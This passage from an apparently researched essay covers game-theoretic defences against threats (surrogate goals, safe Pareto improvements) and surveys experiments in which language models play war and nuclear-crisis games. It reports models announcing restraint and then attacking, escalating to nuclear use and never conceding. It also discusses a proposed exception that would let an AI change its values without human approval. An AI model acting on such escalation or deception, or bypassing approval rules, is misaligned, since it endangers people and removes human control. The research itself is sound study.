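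Suppose the Target faces a threat and gives in 90% of the time. It loses 5.5 on average without the surrogate goal and 4.5 with it. The surrogate goal removes the loss from executed threats but not the losses from extortion, which are larger in this example. Baumann makes the same point and adds that surrogate goals can be combined with other defences.

The scheme also depends on the representative taking surrogate threats almost exactly as seriously as real ones. A threat against the real goal brings the Threatener 4.30 on average. A threat against the surrogate goal brings 4.31 if the representative gives in 90% of the time. If the representative gives in only 89% of the time, the surrogate threat brings 4.24, and the Threatener goes back to threatening the real goal.

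The Target could allow more room for error by choosing a surrogate for which the threatener loses much less by carrying out a threat, but this would invite more threats. With the original payoffs, a threat is worth making if the chance that the Target gives in is above 28.6%. This threshold falls only to 27.5% if the threatener loses 1.9 by carrying out a surrogate threat, but it falls to 16.7% if the threatener loses 1.

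Baumann's ideal is a "threatener-neutral" surrogate, which makes threats neither more nor less attractive than before. If a surrogate made threats less attractive, threateners might punish its adoption by targeting the real goal. Neutrality is hard to maintain because new mining technology, for example, could make platinum spheres cheap. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as another obstacle. If only Bob knows which threat is easier for him to carry out, Alice can't set the terms accurately.

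The original post gives several other conditions. The surrogate should rarely occur naturally, so that it doesn't distract Alice from her other aims. It should also be separate from what she already values. If she chose to care about preventing murder, a single death threat would target both the surrogate and something she already values. A goal that depends on the size of the sphere may be safer than a yes-or-no goal, because a threatener who wants more pressure can then make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

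Bob must also believe that Alice has changed. If he doesn't, he threatens her life as before, and she is no worse off than without the surrogate, since she still cares about living. But once she has changed, she has a reason to hide it, because news of her fear of platinum spheres could attract threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. Alice may later want a second surrogate to protect the first, and then a third. Clifton warns that each new goal must be slightly more attractive to threaten, so a long series could make her give up far more than one surrogate would.

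### Bargaining as if a war were still possible

Both sides make threats in the commitment game, so both would need to change. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops a general theory of such changes. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is safe if this holds whatever the parties would otherwise have done, so they can adopt it without predicting how the original game would have ended.

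In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want an empty desert where oil has been found. Each can send an army or only its leader, and can either demand the desert or leave it to the other. Each parliament delegates these choices to an expert commission. An army beats a leader, so without further instructions both commissions would send armies, which might fight. The parliaments can instead tell the commissions to send only leaders, but to treat a clash between the leaders' demands as if it were a war.

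| Who demands the desert | Payoffs if both send armies | Payoffs in the commissions' instructions | What the countries really get if both send leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same game under new labels. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose a move that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. If they would have gone to war over the desert, they now send two leaders with conflicting demands, and nobody dies. In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, and they clash in 1 of 16 encounters. Replacing war with this harmless clash raises each country's average payoff from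 0.75 to 1.

Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one. If only Aliceland kept its army at home, Bobbesia could invade and gain 5 while Aliceland lost 5.

A simulated war works in a similar way. The parties bargain, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a computer simulation instead of fighting. The Center on Long-Term Risk covers this scheme and surrogate goals in its research agenda of April 2026, and cites historical precedents such as single combat and "counting coup", in which warriors on the North American plains won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. A duel in the *Iliad* shows one difficulty. The Greeks and Trojans agree to let two champions settle the war, but the truce breaks down soon after the fight.

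Suppose two parties in the running example replace the crash with a simulated one in which each loses 0.5 on average. If both still commit 10% of the time, they clash in 1% of encounters, and each party's expected loss from clashes falls from 0.1 to 0.005, a twentieth of what it was.

But the two sides may not behave as before. If the other side commits with probability *q*, the expected payoff is now 1 − 1.5*q* from committing and −*q* from refraining. Committing is better for every *q*, because a simulated crash is less bad than yielding. The game has changed from Chicken to a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides always commit and each gets −0.5, five times the original loss.

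| Payoff from a clash | How often each side commits | Chance of a clash | Expected payoff, each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (real) | 10% | 1% | −0.1 |
| −0.5 (simulated) | 10% | 1% | −0.005 |
| −0.5 (simulated) | 45% | 20% | −0.1 |
| −0.5 (simulated) | 100% | 100% | −0.5 |

The simulation therefore helps as long as each side commits in less than about 45% of encounters. If both sides respond fully to the smaller loss from a simulated crash, it helps only if that loss is less than 0.1 for each of them. The gain depends on keeping the parties as cautious as they were when a clash could ruin them. In the desert example, the commissions' instructions did this. Parties that bargain for themselves would have to bind themselves to ignore the smaller loss.

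### Paying an outsider instead of crashing

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains why the payoffs in plain Chicken can't be made milder without changing the players' incentives. A player's incentives stay the same if we multiply all its payoffs by one positive number and add a constant. In three of the four outcomes in the running example, raising one player's payoff would lower the other's, so the payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 have to stay as they are. Those values fix the multiplier and the constant, so −10 must stay too. Delegates with altered goals don't solve the problem by themselves, because plain Chicken has no spare, harmless moves like sending a leader.

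Payments between the players can improve the game, but only if their payoffs differ. Suppose winning is worth 2 to the first player and 1 to the second. Their combined payoff is then highest when the first player wins. Payments based on that outcome can reduce the first player's loss in a crash from 10 to 6 without changing its incentives, though the second player would still lose 10.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's most surprising proposal does work in symmetric Chicken. The players replace the real game with a symbolic one, for example by writing "commit" or "refrain" on slips of paper and revealing them together. If both write "commit", each pays 10 to an outsider who bought the right to this money in advance, and neither carries out a threat. Both players still lose 10 from a clash, so their incentives haven't changed, but nothing is destroyed.

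With the running payoffs, the outsider receives 20 if both players commit. If the chance of this is 1%, the right to that payment is worth 0.2. The players sell the right for 0.2 and split the price, which raises each player's expected payoff from −0.1 to 0. They don't need to agree on the chance of a clash, because any positive price is a gain whether or not they clash.

The sale works only under strict conditions. The players must not make other commitments before it, since they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. The buyer profits from a clash, so it must have no way to influence the players. The price must stay hidden until after play, because it would reveal how likely the buyer thinks a clash is. Most importantly, the players must be able to pay. A company can hand over money, but a state that has threatened a city has nothing to transfer that would hurt as much as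 losing the city.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the other schemes on randomly generated games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine moves per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common, and larger. It also tended to make them harder to agree on, because payments let the players bargain over who gets the gains.

### A floor under the losses

If two parties prefer different safe improvements, they again face a bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for players who submit programs that can read each other, as in program equilibrium. Each player submits the program that seems best given its beliefs about the other. The paper doesn't assume that those beliefs are correct, so two overconfident players can still clash.

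Their programs can renegotiate in three steps:

1. Each program works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans.
2. If some other outcome would be better for both, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead. This set can depend on the other side's program.
3. If the two sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome in it improves on for both sides. Otherwise the programs follow their original plans.

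In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. The first employer gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, and the second gets the reverse. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and the meeting happens only if both assistants choose the same slot. If each insists on its employer's favourite slot, both employers get 0. A program that names only its favourite slot as a fallback would repeat the deadlock. If both programs also accept slot 3, each employer gets 1.

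The theorem's guaranteed minimum is the lowest payoff a player can get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. This minimum is 1 in the scheduling game and −1 in the running example, where a player's worst efficient outcome is to yield while the other wins. Under the theorem's assumptions, a player that would otherwise get less than the minimum always has a modified program that it likes at least as well as its original one. If both players in the running example use such programs, neither gets less than −1, however aggressive their original plans were.

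The proof depends on an offer that seems to carry no risk. After a crash, each program adds to its list the outcomes that give the other side −1 and its own side −1 or more. This offer doesn't reward the other side for standing firm, because that side could also have got −1 by yielding. The lists overlap where both sides get exactly −1. The players could reach this point by each giving up something worth 1, or by a lottery with a 90% chance that both refrain and a 10% chance of a real crash. The lottery guarantees each side at least −1 only on average, so the disaster can still happen.

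The theorem assumes that each player is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and that adding these outcomes to its list won't lead the other to remove outcomes it would have preferred. It also assumes that players choose the program that accepts more outcomes when two seem equally good, can read each other's code exactly, and know each other's payoffs.

The assumption about punishment looks doubtful once players respond to the floor itself. If each side loses only 1 in a clash, committing yields 1 − 2*q* and refraining yields −*q*, so committing is better unless the other side is certain to commit. If both sides therefore commit, they clash every time and each gets −1, ten times the average loss in the original mixed equilibrium. In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges a closely related flaw in the 2024 paper's programs, which offer the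 fallback to any opponent willing to renegotiate, including one that bargains harder because of the offer. The proposed repair is to withhold the fallback from opponents that bargain harder because of it, but the formal details remain to be checked.

More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily lift the players above the floor. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe players who must make some improvement in every round, but who each expect the other to concede nearly everything in the last one. Each therefore makes only tiny offers while waiting for that concession. Every round makes both slightly better off, but they finish barely above −1 in the running example.

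### Who would join, and when

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, published its agenda because these schemes may fail even where they would benefit everyone. Its researchers think advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but they worry that the systems or their developers will first make some other commitment that rules such improvements out.

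A party might refuse to join because it expects other members to bargain harder once a clash does less damage. The natural response is to join only with parties whose demands don't depend on whether it joins, a property the agenda calls participation independence. But this doesn't protect a member from outsiders, who may bargain harder against it because they know it has joined. Two parties willing to join a scheme may also insist on different ones.

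Participation independence may also be too weak. In the agenda's example, a party demands 60% of a prize whether or not its opponent has joined, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent would stay out. It raised its demand because it expected most opponents to join. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the party to make the same demand it would have made with that knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

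A simulation scheme that makes most clashes harmless can still make real crashes more common. Suppose, with the running payoffs, that four in five opponents have joined such a scheme, and a member always commits because clashes between members do little harm. The member can't tell members from outsiders before it commits. If outsiders commit 10% of the time, the member ends up in a real crash in 2% of all its encounters, twice as often as in the original game.

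Surrogate goals may solve part of this problem if the parties adopt them early enough. If an AI system has the surrogate goal before it decides what to demand, it has a reason to keep its demands moderate to avoid provoking threats. If its owner sets the demands first and adds the surrogate goal afterwards, the owner knows that an executed threat will do no real harm and can therefore demand more. An opponent that cares about foreknowledge independence would then have good reason not to cooperate.

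Joining late is also risky because the parties may already have bound themselves to clashing demands. Each could promise beforehand to drop its demand if it discovers a conflict, but may fear the other will exploit this promise by asking for more. An unconditional commitment can then look safer to both.

The 2024 theorem doesn't settle how early to join, because its players choose their programs independently of each other. The Center reports that in unpublished work the main argument seems to hold when one side moves first, but it hasn't confirmed this. It is also unclear how well the schemes work when a party can't verify how its opponent would have acted in other circumstances. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores commitments that others can verify after the event, which is a less demanding basis.

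Ordinary safety rules could also block these schemes by accident. In one example from the agenda, developers forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consultation is impossible, and considers the added risk minimal. That may be optimistic, since the system would have to judge whether a change to its values was a surrogate goal and whether anyone was left to ask.

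## Experiments with people, automated threats and language models

Surrogate goals and simulated wars will work only if real parties respond to threats roughly as the theory assumes. Researchers have begun to test these responses by surveying people about threats and by having learning algorithms and language models play conflict games. Of the studies described here, only one uses the payoffs of Chicken, and none lets two players commit at the same time.

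### A threat that a computer would carry out

Kahn's doomsday machine was imaginary, but during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, called Dead Hand or Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that once someone had turned it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and had lost contact with the Soviet leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

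Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether full automation would help an aggressor. Their surveys cover only one side of a game of Chicken, that of a driver who has just seen the other throw out the steering wheel. Respondents can't bind themselves to anything, and the survey doesn't specify payoffs. It describes a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces.

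Everyone in the first survey read a vague warning and then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one version, President Vladimir Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, a computer would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, participants also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order.

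The first survey, in September 2023, covered 800 members of the British public. When the threat was explicit, 56% thought a nuclear launch more likely than not if NATO ignored the warning, compared with 35% when it was vague. The share willing to use missiles and aircraft anyway was 45% with the explicit threat and 54% with the vague one. Automation strengthened the threat further. Respondents put the probability of a launch about 12 percentage points higher when the computer was in control than when Putin was, and the share strongly opposed to defying Russia was 20% rather than 11%.

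This survey told respondents outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left that sentence out of a second survey, of about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, and a third survey, of 117 British members of parliament (MPs) in October 2024. They report in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that automation made the MPs nine percentage points more likely to support backing down, but that the MPs did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable.

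Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, and that this made them more cautious. A party that cares only about its expected payoff would not react this way. If a crash lowers its payoff by 10, a risk known to be 8% and an uncertain risk that averages 8% both lower its expected payoff by 0.8. So the explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty itself. The effect may also be fragile, since a difference of nine percentage points among 117 people is only about ten people.

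### Whether automation would pay

Schwartz and Horowitz strongly advise against automation, but they conclude that it gives leaders a modest advantage and might tempt some of them. Under the running payoffs, the temptation seems limited. Suppose a leader gains 1 if a threat works. If the threat fails, a leader who controls the weapons can back down and lose nothing, while one who has automated them loses 10. If automation raises the chance of success by nine percentage points, it is worthwhile only if the threat would have worked more than 90% of the time without it.

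A leader who is already losing a war has more reason to gamble. If failure would leave this leader with a payoff of −5 even under human control, automation becomes worthwhile once the original threat has about an 80% chance of success. Both calculations make the rough assumption that the change in the MPs' opinions can be treated as a change in what a government would do.

Leaders would do even better by falsely claiming to have automated their weapons, because they could gain the nine points and still be able to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise this incentive to bluff. They also doubt that anyone could verify a claim of automation, because a state would not show an enemy the source code of its launch system.

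An unverified claim may still deter the target, because with the payoffs in the running example it should yield whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the system is real. But a government that has repeatedly caught its rival bluffing may put the chance below 10%, and then even a genuine system will not deter it.

Automation also removes the person who might notice a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a computer error and did not pass it on. Members of the public in the surveys thought automated threats made accidental launches more likely, but the MPs did not.

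In these surveys, the target sees a commitment in time and has made none of its own. Commitment should work best in that situation, yet many respondents did not change their minds. The surveys do not show what people would do if their own government had also automated its weapons, or could do so before learning about Russia's.

### Algorithms that learn to play Chicken

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses Chicken with the same payoffs as the running example, so in its mixed equilibrium each player also drives on 10% of the time. The "AI" players are simple learning algorithms that estimate the value of each move from past results, and the "human" players are formulas based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk. No people or language models took part, and players have no separate option to bind themselves.

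In prospect theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and give losses more weight than equal gains. Waldner and colleagues use a standard estimate, in which a loss counts 2.25 times as much. This weighting alone should make Chicken safer. If we multiply the losses in the running example by 2.25 and leave the gain at 1, the commitment rate in the mixed equilibrium falls from 10% to about 4.7%, and the probability of a crash falls from 1% to about 0.2%.

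One type of simulated human, which Waldner and colleagues call "aware", nevertheless crashed in every round against its own kind. It knows all the payoffs and assumes that the other player will make the best reply to whatever it does. It reasons as follows:

1. If it drives on, the other player's best reply is to swerve, so it gets 1.
2. If it swerves, the other player's best reply is to drive on, so it gets −1.
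3. It prefers 1 to −1, so it drives on.

Two players who reason this way both drive on and lose 10. Their aversion to losses does not prevent this, because neither player considers that they might crash. Each assumes that the other will see its move and respond, although both move at the same time.

The same rigid player did well against algorithms that learned from experience. A learner loses 10 whenever it drives on against this player and only 1 when it swerves, so it learns to swerve. This resembles Wei Dai's problem of "stupid winners". But each simulation ran for 50,000 rounds, which gave the learner many crashes to learn from, an opportunity that two parties with nuclear weapons would not get.

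When two learners with no memory of earlier rounds played each other, one usually ended up driving on while the other swerved. With a memory of the last two rounds, some pairs instead settled into swerving about 80% or 60% of the time. If their choices had been independent, they would have crashed in 4% or 16% of rounds, and each would have lost an average of 0.4 or 1.6 per round. But in two of the three versions of the experiment, learners earned close to 0 on average, apparently because they used their memory to avoid driving on together, perhaps by taking turns.

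Waldner and colleagues found no clear advantage for the "AI" players over the "human" ones. They present the work as an early framework for comparing preferences, not a prediction of how people and AI systems would behave. The most useful result for the commitment game is that the two "aware" players crash into each other. They crash because of how they reason, and would do so with any payoffs that rank the outcomes as Chicken does.

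### Language models that can attack first

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI), Sonnet (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) in a game with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The models learned that the best outcome was attacking alone, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and finally being attacked without attacking. They could not bind themselves to either move.

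In each period, every agent chose whether to attack or do nothing, without seeing the others' choices. The first attack ended the game. If nobody attacked, the game stopped after ten periods, although in most versions the agents did not know about this limit. Each model played 20 games of each version, making 80 games per version and 320 in all.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in war | Average number of peaceful periods before a war |
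|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents, length unknown | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, told there were ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents, length unknown, with public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

In the basic version, both agents attacked in about half the wars, and only one attacked in the rest. Nearly all the wars began in the first period, so about half of all agents must have attacked then. That would be reckless in Chicken with the running payoffs, but it is much easier to justify in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

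In the games with a known end, if both agents expect an attack in the tenth and last period, each gains by attacking in the ninth, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Chupilkin found that the models often reasoned this way, and all 80 of these games ended in war. In Chicken the argument fails at its first step, because a player who is sure the other will attack in the last period does better to yield.

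Public messages reduced the share of wars by 22.5 percentage points, although an agent could promise restraint and still attack. Chupilkin attributes the reduction to signalling and reciprocity. The timing of the wars makes this doubtful, because agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and almost all the wars, with or without messages, began in the first. Most of the difference therefore arose before any agent had read a message. The prospect of communication seems to have done more to prevent wars than the messages themselves.

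It is uncertain whether messages would help in Chicken. Players who want to avoid a crash could use them to agree on who yields. But each player could also announce that it was going to drive on, and some of Chupilkin's agents used their messages to assert dominance or announce a first strike.

### Nuclear crises between language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated crises between language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of one of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The scoring differed from that of Chicken, and the models could not bind themselves to a course of action.

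Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and separately chose its actual one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and each side chose without seeing the other's choice. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. A game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose strategic nuclear war on the same turn.

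| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached strategic nuclear war | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. The mildest move they made was to return to the starting position, which they chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the opponent retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the moves at the nuclear level, and after only 18% of those that went as far as tactical use.

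The scoring explains part of these alarming figures. Any territory one side lost went to the other, so conceding had little benefit. The absence of concessions therefore doesn't show that the same models would refuse to yield in Chicken, where yielding can prevent a much larger loss. Payne considers two other explanations. Training may have made escalation easier for the models to learn than surrender, or the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

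The prompts may also have encouraged aggression. They described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and some scenarios warned that an opportunity might not come again. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but weaker evidence of how aggressive any of them would be under neutral instructions.

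### Wrong guesses and accidents

Payne's most relevant finding for the commitment game is that GPT-5.2's opponents had often seen it hold back and wrongly expected it to do so again when it faced a deadline. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. When the scenario set a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. The median of its highest escalation levels rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000.

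In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike. It still predicted only another threat, but GPT-5.2 struck that turn. In another game, Claude was close to winning on the eleventh of twelve turns and interpreted GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. When the models underestimated an opponent's next move, they were off by an average of 135 to 179 points.

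The same kind of error can cause a crash in Chicken. Payne's games show that language models can make it even when they have a record of the opponent's behaviour. In most of the games, however, the mistake led to victory for one side rather than disaster for both.

Payne also added accidents to the simulation. Whenever a model chose a move at the nuclear level, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell. These accidents work like Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. With a 10% risk per turn, a side that stays at the nuclear level for ten turns has about a 65% chance of at least one accident. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident, and Gemini chose it deliberately once.

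Payne also concludes that conflict can speed up when both sides find each other's threats credible, but the evidence for this is weaker. Two copies of Claude, which rated each other as highly credible, were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible but played for 40 turns without using any. Each model played only one game against itself, so the contrast may reflect the models' different styles more than their credibility.

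### From simulation to real stakes

A single game can show that a language model is capable of certain behaviour, such as announcing restraint and then attacking, but not how often it would behave that way in a real crisis. Nobody dies in a simulation, and the model's aims come largely from its prompt. A model that treats the crisis as a contest may escalate because escalating wins the game.

Such results should also be taken seriously because a language model advising a government would receive a description of the crisis in words, much as it does in a simulation, and might not be able to tell the two apart. If so, its behaviour in the simulation would be a fair guide to its behaviour in a real crisis described in similar terms. But small changes in the description can matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 looked safe in the games without a deadline and dangerous in those with one, so testing only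 one kind of scenario would have been misleading. Payne concedes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

Comparing models with people helps show whether a simulation itself encourages aggression. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. People in war games can be aggressive too. Schwartz and Horowitz describe games in which officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups that had this option launched a nuclear attack.

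The models in these studies are already old for this field, and newer ones may behave differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) tests frontier language models in scenarios of escalation, nuclear proliferation and arms control. A standard set of scenarios should at least make it easier to compare successive generations of models.

### A test of simultaneous binding threats

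An experiment to test the commitment game itself would have to combine features that these studies have separately. Two players would choose at the same time whether to commit, with the payoffs of Chicken. If one committed and the other did not yield, software would carry out the threat without asking the committed player again. They would play only once, so that neither could learn from a crash or punish the other later.

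Chupilkin's game would need fairly small changes. Exchanging the two lowest ranks would make mutual attack the worst outcome and turn the game into Chicken. The players would also need numerical payoffs instead of a ranking, because the commitment rate in the mixed equilibrium depends on how bad the crash is. People could play for money, each starting with 11 units so that a crash would leave them with 1 instead of in debt.

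Before the players choose, the experimenters should also ask each one how likely the other is to commit. A player who says 5% and commits has calculated correctly from a belief that may be wrong. One who says 50% and commits has either miscalculated or cares about something other than the payoffs. A count of crashes would not distinguish the two, but better information could help the first player and would do little for the second.

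Comparing several versions of the game would show the effect of being able to commit. In one version, players would only choose whether to drive on or swerve, as in the ordinary game of Chicken that Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah studied in the laboratory in the 1960s. In another, they could also bind themselves beforehand. In a third, one player would sometimes see the other's commitment in time to yield. According to the earlier calculation, if this happens half the time, the equilibrium crash rate should double from 1% to 2%.

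Detecting differences this small requires a large experiment. If the true crash rate is 1%, there is about an 81% chance that 21 games will produce no crashes. Researchers would need about 2,300 games of each version to distinguish reliably between crash rates of 1% and 2%. That would be expensive with people but feasible with language models. Commitment rates are easier to measure than crash rates because every player in every game provides an observation.

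Two copies of the same language model, given the same prompt, may tend to make the same choice. If a model commits 10% of the time, two copies crash in 1% of games when they choose independently, but in 10% when they always choose alike, and in that case neither ever wins. An experiment would therefore need to include games between copies of one model as well as games between different models, and report them separately.
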